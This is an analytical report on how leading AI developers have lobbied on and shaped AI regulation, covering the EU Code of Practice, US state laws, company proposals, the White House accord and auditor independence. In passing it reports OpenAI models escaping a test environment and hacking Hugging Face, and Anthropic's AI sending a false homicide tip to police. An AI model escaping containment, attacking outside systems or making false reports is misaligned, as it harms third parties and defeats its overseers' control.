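The safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models, and much of it follows the companies' existing practices. Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, defines risk levels based largely on what a model can do, tests its models against them and applies precautions. As in California, each company sets its own thresholds. Three of the four risks that signatories must assess had close counterparts in company frameworks. The fourth, harmful manipulation, was more contested. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, three months before the Code required signatories to assess manipulation.

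The Code is stricter than the California law in several ways. Signatories must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable and must not go ahead if they aren't. Companies made the same promise at Seoul, but SB 53 left it out. Each company still judges by its own criteria. Signatories must also give the AI Office their framework and a report on each model, normally by the time of release. They must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a much shorter deadline than California's for critical safety incidents. But the public may learn less than in California, because the Code asks signatories to publish only a summary of the framework, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce a risk.

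Companies won some of their arguments about this chapter too, as a comparison of industry's requests with the final text shows.

| Second draft | What industry papers asked for | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Providers must assess large-scale illegal discrimination | Make it optional | Not on the mandatory list |
| Copyright due diligence on third-party datasets | Delete it, or require only reasonable efforts | No specific measure |
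| A set percentage of engineering hours for risk assessment | Let providers choose their methods | Adequate resources, with no set percentage |
| Reports on adherence and adequacy every six months | Update only after major changes in risk | Yearly framework reviews, and six-monthly reports on a company's most capable models, with exceptions |
| Extensive access for outside evaluators on request | Accept alternatives such as bug bounties | Outside evaluation required, with exceptions |

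Some of these requests were sensible. *Key opportunities for improvement* argued that a fixed percentage of engineering hours would lock in current methods and discourage automated testing, and a disinterested regulator might agree. The companies' clearest defeat was on outside evaluation. A signatory must let outsiders test its model unless the model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the process, or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Neither state's framework law requires outside testing.

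The Code has also influenced the companies. Shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

### The threat not to sign

The companies had leverage mainly because they could refuse to sign. A code without Google, OpenAI or Microsoft would have looked like a failure, and the Commission needed something ready before the Act's duties took effect on August 2, 2025. A civil society representative told the campaign groups that officials would therefore concede enough to get the companies to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati, who were outside the negotiations, made the same criticism, arguing that some in the EU judged the Code's success by whether companies signed it.

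Companies used this leverage openly. In February 2025 Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on whether it would. About a week later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". She also had other reasons to promise this. According to EPRS (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the Commission had made cutting red tape a priority and now had to apply an act from the previous term. The US government's mission to the EU also sent a letter objecting to the Code.

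A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act, which binds every provider that sells in the EU, and must show by other adequate means that it does. The Commission could also have approved the Code for the whole EU through an implementing act, or written common rules itself if no adequate code was ready in time. Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission was not making full use of its leverage.

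Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Nearly all the other leading Western developers signed. The Commission's page lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with smaller companies such as Cohere and Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach.

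CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, said on the day the final Code was published that it still imposed "a disproportionate burden" (*AI Act*, 2025). Trade associations say this about most regulation, so it is weak evidence that the companies did not get what they wanted. Meta's refusal to sign is better evidence, because Meta gave up an easier way to comply. At a minimum, the concessions did not satisfy every large developer.

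### Corrosive rather than entry-barrier capture

If the Code is a case of capture, it is mostly corrosive capture. The companies asked the drafters to delete duties, make them optional or loosen their wording. There is little sign that they asked for anything that would burden rivals more than themselves, and some of their successes probably helped smaller competitors. A company trying to keep start-ups out would have had good reason to defend the due diligence measure, because a start-up that trains on public datasets would struggle to check the copyright status of millions of works, whereas Google can afford lawyers and licences.

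The identical wording in Google's and Microsoft's papers also fits this reading, since Carpenter and Moss expect competitors to unite behind weaker rules.

The safety chapter is the part of the code most likely to act as a barrier to entry, because it turns the leading developers' existing practice into a standard, giving them the same head start as the state framework laws do. But the chapter applies to few companies and allows smaller firms to comply in simpler ways. The drafters also had their own reasons to start from the companies' frameworks, which were the most developed examples available.

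By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the companies' intent and effort are well documented. It is harder to show that they caused the changes to the Code, and the Act's definition of systemic risk is a plausible alternative explanation for the change on discrimination. The evidence is stronger for third-party datasets, where a duty that industry attacked was first softened in the way one industry paper proposed and then removed. Even there, the capture would be weak in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the Code still requires much that the companies would not otherwise have to do. The remedy would be to restore the missing duties, since repealing the Code would leave the public with less protection.

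### Complaints to the Ombudsman

Critics have taken the issue to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions but can't overturn their decisions. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl prepared a complaint about the contractors. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* reports their argument that the Commission should have rejected bidders with a commercial interest in the rules. The groups had some precedent. In 2023 the Commission cancelled a consultancy's contract for a merger policy study because people might see the result as biased, according to an Ombudsman case summary. No outcome of the complaint about the Code's contractors appears to be public.

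The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has opened two related inquiries. One, from September 2025, concerns technical standards for high-risk AI systems, which two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing at the Commission's request. Companies can show that they comply with the law by following such standards. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that large technology companies dominate the drafting committee and that its membership and minutes are secret. The Commission had said that it was not responsible for what the bodies produce or how they produce it. Anjinho replied in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that this position seemed difficult to reconcile with recent rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, which require the Commission to monitor such work in detail.

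The other inquiry, opened in February 2026, concerns the Code directly. The Act requires providers to keep information on the energy their models consume, but a member of the European Parliament complained that the Code seems to excuse them from this in some circumstances. The Commission answered that it could only judge whether the Code as a whole was adequate. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* reports that Anjinho asked the Commission to explain this position. Neither inquiry appears to have led to a published decision yet.

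Both times, the Commission essentially replied that outsiders had written the text and that it could not or need not answer for the details. If that is correct, officials may never have to justify the change when a company gets a clause softened during drafting. This makes the unequal access to the drafters more serious.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models during their first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

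The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. In December, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, explained in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. The Code has therefore become the standard even for companies that refused to sign it, such as Meta, and any weakness that lobbying left in the text could benefit them too.

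The requests covered two subjects on which the companies had resisted the drafters. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how much access leading developers give to outside evaluators (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law. Many developers had published only sketchy summaries of their training data, or none. On September 11, after a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Regnier said that the Commission could recall models from the market in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents.

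Critics doubt that the EU can enforce its rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the AI Office has only about 40 people in its AI safety unit. When OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, it was unclear whether the Act applied, because it generally exempts testing before release. In November, three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders in an open letter to use the full range of penalties. They also called on the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims, because the most demanding duties still rely on what companies declare about themselves (summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk, 2026).

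## What leading developers have asked lawmakers for and what they have opposed

The leading developers mostly asked for weaker rules in Brussels. In the United States since 2023, they have rarely agreed with one another, and OpenAI in particular has asked for opposite things at different times. Neither record fits well with a common version of the capture charge, which holds that incumbents want safety regulation because it keeps competitors out.

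### From licences to preemption, 2023 to 2025

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did much to create the belief that incumbents want regulation. On May 16, 2023, he told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can revoke those licences. He said the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects, though they would still have to follow some rules. At the same hearing, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, warned that heavy requirements could do little except keep out "the little players".

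Altman's proposed exemption for small firms helps his case but doesn't settle it. A licence requirement for the most capable models does not burden a start-up until it has grown enough to threaten OpenAI. The Civil Aeronautics Board similarly left operators of small planes largely alone while admitting no new trunk airline for decades.

Other large companies disagreed about licensing from the start. IBM's witness at the hearing opposed a new agency. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, endorsed licensing nine days later. Google told the Commerce Department in June 2023 that it preferred that existing regulators, not a "Department of AI", handle AI.

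In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, a bill with enforceable duties and a real chance of passing. OpenAI argued that frontier safety was a federal matter. Anthropic asked Senator Wiener to limit the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. After he amended the bill, Anthropic wrote to Governor Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that the company wasn't certain. Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI, supported the bill. The other large developers gave little public sign that they saw SB 1047 as a useful barrier against their rivals.

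By 2025 OpenAI was asking for protection from state law. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, proposed that companies voluntarily let a federal institute review their models and in return receive preemption, under which federal policy would override state rules on frontier model security (Insurance Journal, 2025). Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) observed that the top AI companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and beating China. Altman had proposed something very like mandatory government approval before a release in 2023, but in May 2025 he told another Senate committee that such a requirement would be "disastrous".

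Congress was then considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Amodei publicly opposed it, and the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. The effort has failed repeatedly, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With Reverse Federalism Strategy*. Anthropic's requests in this period were fairly modest, mainly for transparency laws and chip export controls. Amodei has since written that such measures were "not enough" but had felt like all that was possible.

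Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, shortly before it passed. In August, OpenAI had written to Newsom asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU Code or a testing agreement with the federal government. Two industry groups backed by large technology companies, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, lobbied against the bill. In June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained that New York's RAISE Act was broad enough to threaten smaller companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the weaker version that Governor Hochul signed.

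*The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) lists SB 53 and RAISE among the measures that OpenAI "has supported", which overstates the company's support for SB 53. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) credits OpenAI with influencing both laws.

### Who could block a release

The companies' 2026 proposals all use the language of safety, so a practical way to compare them is to ask who could stop a developer from releasing a model that looks dangerous. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared five companies' policy statements in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* and found that the most consequential disagreement was over whether to slow or stop frontier development at all.

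| Company | Proposal | Who could block or delay a release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Advanced AI Framework, June 2026 | The government, if the model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm |
| Anthropic | Draft bill, leaked October 2026 | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| OpenAI | Essays of July and September 2026 | Not stated; a federal centre would test models |
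| Google | White paper, June 2026 | The developer attests to an industry-funded body that it followed its own framework; the government gets no discretionary power to block |
| Microsoft | Blueprint, 2023 | A new regulator that licenses models |
| Meta | Zuckerberg's essay, August 2026 | Meta's own board |

Microsoft's proposal is among the strictest, but its main source is a blueprint from May 2023, the month Sam Altman testified before the Senate. OpenAI abandoned a similar proposal within two years, so the blueprint is poor evidence of what Microsoft would support now.

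Of the leading developers, Anthropic has asked lawmakers for the most. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which introduced the Advanced AI Framework, said the government should have legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. The company would apply this power only to the largest developers and accept federal preemption only if the federal law was at least as strong as its framework. The Commerce Department soon used such power on Anthropic, ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models and citing undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

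In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went beyond individual releases and argued that the industry should slow how fast models improve. Under this proposal, outside evaluators would work inside each company with employee-like access, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would then seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators and asked governments to require the same of its competitors.

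Amodei added that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Critics could reasonably use that phrase against him, because a slowdown that binds everyone tends to keep the leader ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Karpf noted that Altman and Musk had responded favourably. They would have had little reason to do so if the plan mainly preserved Anthropic's lead over them.

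The October draft bill, which Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico obtained, is harder to defend. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The June framework had required only a "significant risk". Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to the independent evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, objected that the draft did not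 tell the court to weigh the harm from leaving the model available.

The draft would also have overridden SB 53, RAISE and a newer Illinois law, and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that it probably made a dangerous model harder to stop than existing law did. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said the draft translated the June framework into legislative language and left out some things the company wanted. He conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it.

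The bill was lenient to every developer, so it would have been of little use to a company trying to shut out rivals. It looks more like an attempt at corrosive capture. Hashim, who criticises the draft severely, thinks Anthropic wrote it to protect itself from an administration that had already targeted the company. That motive is understandable, but the bill would have left the public worse off.

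Six weeks later Amodei's position was much tougher. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he now said that federal law should mainly set minimum standards that states could exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. During those six weeks, Democrats had won both houses of Congress, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected to make AI legislation more likely. The backlash and the election may both have influenced him.

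Lehane calls OpenAI's approach "reverse federalism". In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), he encourages states to pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard that Congress can adopt. He wants published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, and warns states against "policy creep" and making national security decisions. Encode's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026) reproduces Politico's description of OpenAI as lobbying for laws "the industry can live with". But even Calvin said he was pleasantly surprised when OpenAI backed the Illinois law, which requires outside audits.

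By September Lehane was asking for mandatory national rules and shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He endorsed four California bills and said OpenAI had reconsidered some of them because of the recent jump in capabilities. He still did not say who could stop a company that ignored the standards. In June, when Anthropic first said the world should have the option of a pause, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A government that set rules but could not block a release would have to rely on penalties afterwards.

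Google would leave more to developers. Its paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a private regulatory body under federal supervision. Developers would certify their own compliance to this body before releasing a significantly more capable model.

Meta rejects pre-release review. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg proposes that developers give the government partly trained models, along with engineers to help it fix vulnerable systems, so that officials can prepare while training continues. He warns that delaying American releases "even by a month" could endanger the country's lead. The Cato Institute (2026) reports that the federal government was considering screening models for up to a month, so he was probably objecting to that proposal. Meta's board would approve the company's safety criteria and check each release against them. Zuckerberg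 calls this independent oversight, but he controls most of the votes that elect the board.

### Where the money went

Disclosures filed with Congress show that OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Each spent roughly $3 million in 2025. Meta spent about $26 million that year, though its total covers every subject it lobbies on, including privacy and children's safety.

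Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates), started in August 2025 to fight what its backers call a patchwork of state AI laws. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its main donors were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored RAISE and was running for Congress. Meta put about $65 million into its own super PACs for state races. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

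That makes about $190 million against $20 million, but the figures date from early in the campaign and leave out Public First Action's other donors. They are also an imprecise measure of incumbents' views, because Brockman gave his own money rather than OpenAI's, and Andreessen Horowitz develops no frontier models and invests in many start-ups. Still, if the leading developers had wanted strict state rules as a barrier to entry, more of them would probably have funded candidates who supported such rules.

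### The accusations against Anthropic

The best-known charge of capture came from David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. On October 14, 2025, he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described his fear of AI.

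Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic had supported SB 53 partly because it exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He said harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

Sacks's account of cause and effect is weak. Advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, Wiener had already tried a stricter bill that Anthropic helped to soften, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only days before it passed. Much of the law's content came from Anthropic's practice, but that is a separate complaint from his. Sacks also had an interest in the matter, since he had kept his position at a venture capital firm while working in government.

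Amodei's reply is also incomplete, because most start-ups that buy access to Claude, Anthropic's model, do not want to train a competitor to it. Anthropic could want many start-ups as customers and none as competitors. The revenue exemption is a better answer, at least for start-ups that stay below the threshold.

Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, made a similar charge in September 2026 even though he is an investor in Anthropic. According to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026), he called what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing "very dangerous" and said it risked an oligopoly that controlled policy. He objected to people close to the two companies funding groups that campaigned for stricter rules, so by then more of the industry's money was going to that side.

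Lonsdale is an investor who would profit from Anthropic's dominance, so his warning against it has some credibility. But his firm, 8VC, also backs other technology companies, and he was among the first named supporters of Leading the Future. He gave no example of a rule that would shut out a rival.

### What a lobbying position can prove

Politics explains the changes in OpenAI's requests better than the theory that incumbents use safety rules mainly as a barrier to competitors. OpenAI asked for licences when ChatGPT had alarmed senators, for preemption of state law after a deregulating president had taken office, and for mandatory rules after its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Under the barrier theory, the market leader should ask for strict rules and its challengers should resist them. That fits OpenAI's public position in 2023 and Anthropic's in 2026. It does not fit 2024 and 2025,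 when ChatGPT had far more users than any competing chatbot but OpenAI fought SB 1047 and asked for relief from state law.

A company may support a rule for several reasons besides excluding rivals. If it pays for outside evaluators and a competitor doesn't, it is at a disadvantage that a law requiring everyone to have them would remove. Such a law is designed to raise rivals' costs, but an honest company would also want it if it believed that evaluators prevent disasters, so we can't infer the company's motive from the request alone.

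A more informative test is whether a company proposes terms that would hurt itself. A power to block dangerous models would first affect the company with the most capable one. In 2026 that was often Anthropic, so its June proposal counts in its favour. But in the October draft the company narrowed the power it had most reason to fear, which counts against it. Even the June proposal was convenient for Anthropic in one respect, because it tied penalties to global annual revenue. The same violation could therefore cost Google or Microsoft, which have enormous businesses outside AI, far more than Anthropic.

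A company may oppose a rule that would give it an advantage. The American textile industry fought the cotton dust standard up to the Supreme Court and lost in 1981, yet Viscusi thought the large mills later came to value it. A company may resist such a rule because it sees the costs immediately but the drop in competition only years later, or because it hopes for a cheaper rule that would still keep competitors out.

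Requests for less regulation can also favour the company making them. In his essay, Zuckerberg asks the government to protect distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. That would help open-source developers, as he argues, and also any company trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, including Meta.

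## Oversight bodies and auditors that developers fund or choose

A developer that dislikes a safety rule can try to change the rule's wording or choose who checks its compliance. The choice of auditor is harder for outsiders to criticise because an auditor's decision to skip a test is usually known only to the auditor and the client, whereas anyone can compare two drafts of the EU Code.

Control over who checks compliance can matter more than control over the rule. Suppose a law forbids the release of any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. If the developer picks the evaluator and the evaluator runs easy tests, a dangerous model can be certified and released. Even a vague rule may work quite well if an official who resists pressure decides what it means.

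### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said the company leaders had drafted the accord's principles themselves (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

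The accord has four steps, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
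- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

The accord's structure is much like the one public companies use to check their financial accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board committee. But the accord lacks three protections that financial auditing has. Financial auditors work to accounting standards that their clients did not write. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, and barred those auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

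The company selects and pays the auditor. The accord tells each company to "partner with" one, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Avani Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her criticism is correct, although she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would gain business if the accord required accreditation. Without these definitions, an evaluator could agree to a narrow set of tests, or assess controls that it had helped to design, and customers might mistake its favourable report for a general endorsement.

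The auditor's task is also limited to assessing whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. An honest auditor could therefore report that weak controls were working as designed.

Only the board committee, among the bodies in the four steps, must receive the auditor's findings. How much this helps depends on how independent the board is, and Meta's directors owe their seats to Zuckerberg.

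The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned "consequences" for companies that fall short (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*), but the administration announced no way to enforce the commitments (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

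The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its four steps into laws or regulations. If Congress treated the accord as California treated safety frameworks, it might make auditing compulsory and let the companies choose the auditor. Congress could just as easily keep the four steps and give that choice to someone else, so the accord's influence on a future law isn't necessarily bad.

### What has happened since

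Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. According to *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the task force responded that companies must report such incidents and remedy the harm, and that this was "not optional". This position is much firmer than anything in the accord, which leaves reporting inside the company.

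*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the six companies and the task force agreed to on December 3. By December 31, each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The deadlines, like the accord, are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

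The dates are also in an odd order, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to check. An auditor hired early could help write better standards, but would then be assessing its own work, which is the conflict Desai warned about. The parties have not fully defined the "key areas" that the controls must monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese account of the meeting.

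### Google's regulator and Anthropic's lottery

Google's June paper proposes a private regulator called the Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO). The industry would fund FARO under government supervision, and developers would certify their own compliance to it before major releases. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, established audit firms would also audit developers once a year, focusing at first on whether each company had followed its own stated process. Audited companies would get three procedural protections.

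FARO resembles the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). On July 14, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modeled on FINRA. Within a week, the administration was considering a similar body, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

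Three policy researchers criticised Hassabis's plan in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. According to a Chinese summary, 虎嗅网's *美国拟建新AI监管机构，五大难题待解，对中国有何启示？* (2026), they see industry funding as a built-in conflict of interest, much like a company paying for its own evaluation. They expect the proposed body to become a certification department for the industry unless its founders address this conflict at the start. They also point out that tests of frontier models, unlike checks on stockbrokers, may uncover matters of national intelligence value. They would separate setting standards, building testing infrastructure and carrying out evaluations rather than risk having a single body do all three.

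Industry funding seems less of a problem when the payments are compulsory. A brokerage firm that dislikes FINRA's findings can't take its fees to a more lenient regulator. New York's new AI office will remain a state body even though large developers pay for it. A company that hires its own auditor, however, can replace a strict one when the contract ends.

FARO's bigger weakness is that it would have little to decide. Even an independent body can't do much if developers write the process, certify that they followed it and release the model anyway. Steele (2026) draws a similar lesson from finance in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, arguing that self-regulatory bodies there can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

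Anthropic's June framework would assign assessors to developers at random, so an assessor would not lose a client for reporting unfavorable findings. The agency with the power to block a release could also run its own tests.

There is good evidence that this kind of change works, though it comes from factories. The Indian state of Gujarat required polluting plants to hire private auditors, whom the plants chose and paid. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a two-year experiment there and published the results in 2013. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants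 they audited cut pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so its results can't be attributed to random assignment alone. Repeating the measurements probably mattered a good deal, and that would be harder with AI. Two inspectors can measure the smoke from the same chimney, but AI evaluators don't yet agree on which tests show that a model is safe.

| | White House accord | Google's FARO | Anthropic's June framework |
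|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the assessor | The developer | Open, but an established audit firm | Random assignment |
| Who pays | The developer | Industry funds FARO | Open |
| Who sets the test | The developer designs the controls that the auditor checks | At first, the developer's own process is the standard | The agency can run its own tests |
| Who sees the result | The board committee | FARO gets the developer's certificate | The agency sees its own tests, and developers have wide disclosure duties |
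| Who can stop a release | The developer | The developer | The agency |

The comparison by Pielemeier and colleagues does not specify who would choose the audit firms in Google's plan or who would pay the assessors in Anthropic's. A developer that paid its assigned assessor directly could still delay payment or dispute the scope of the work, so the central fund in Gujarat is worth copying. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit evaluators and fund their work, because safety claims now rest on tests by the companies or by vendors they select.

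Of the three designs, Anthropic's gives the developer the least control over its overseer. But an independent assessment is less useful if nobody has to act on it, and Anthropic's October draft bill would not have required the court to defer to the assessment.

Government involvement doesn't guarantee that the public will see any results either. The administration kept confidential its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of June 2. In September, a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

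### When competitors agree to slow down

The accord also commits the six companies to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. American law usually lets competitors agree on a safety test, but an agreement about when to release products is much riskier. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a plain agreement between competitors to limit output as one of the clearest violations. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all held back their next models for six months, their customers would go without better products, while each company could stop worrying that a rival would release first. Customers harmed by a violation can sue for three times their losses.

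Sincere concern about safety may be no defence under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, refusing to accept that competition itself could be dangerous. The case for pacing AI rests on a rather similar claim, that racing makes developers careless. Trump's approval of the accord would not protect the companies either. In 1940 the Court ruled that oil companies could not excuse a scheme to raise prices by showing that officials had tacitly approved it.

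A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would exempt some cooperation on AI safety from the antitrust laws. Letting companies swap test results and incident reports would do little harm to competition, and much of this sharing is probably legal already. But if the exemption also let them agree on release dates, it would permit the conduct that antitrust law exists to prevent.

Supporters of an exemption have a serious argument. A developer that wants more time for safety work may be willing to slow down only if its rivals do too, but it can't ask them without legal risk. Lawyers may also advise against harmless cooperation because the penalties for a mistake are so large.

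Most antitrust experts seem unconvinced that AI companies need special protection to coordinate a slowdown. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a politically mixed panel, and the most common answer was that companies need no exemption but would benefit from guidance. The Justice Department can already give such guidance in a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Several panellists distrusted Congress to write a sensible exemption, and one pointed out that agencies can withdraw outdated guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law. The panel's scepticism is striking because the Chamber is a business lobby and an exemption would favour large companies.

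One panellist recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A good example is the electrical code that many American states and cities adopt. In 1980 the association that wrote the code considered approving plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic, and they won by four votes. The steel makers had raised a legitimate question about toxic fumes in a fire, but they settled it by packing the meeting. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law applied to their conduct.

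Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". That assumes bad faith, which is hard to show and isn't needed to argue against a broad exemption. If the government orders every developer to delay a dangerous model, the companies can obey the order without making an agreement among themselves. Another panellist preferred regulation of this kind.

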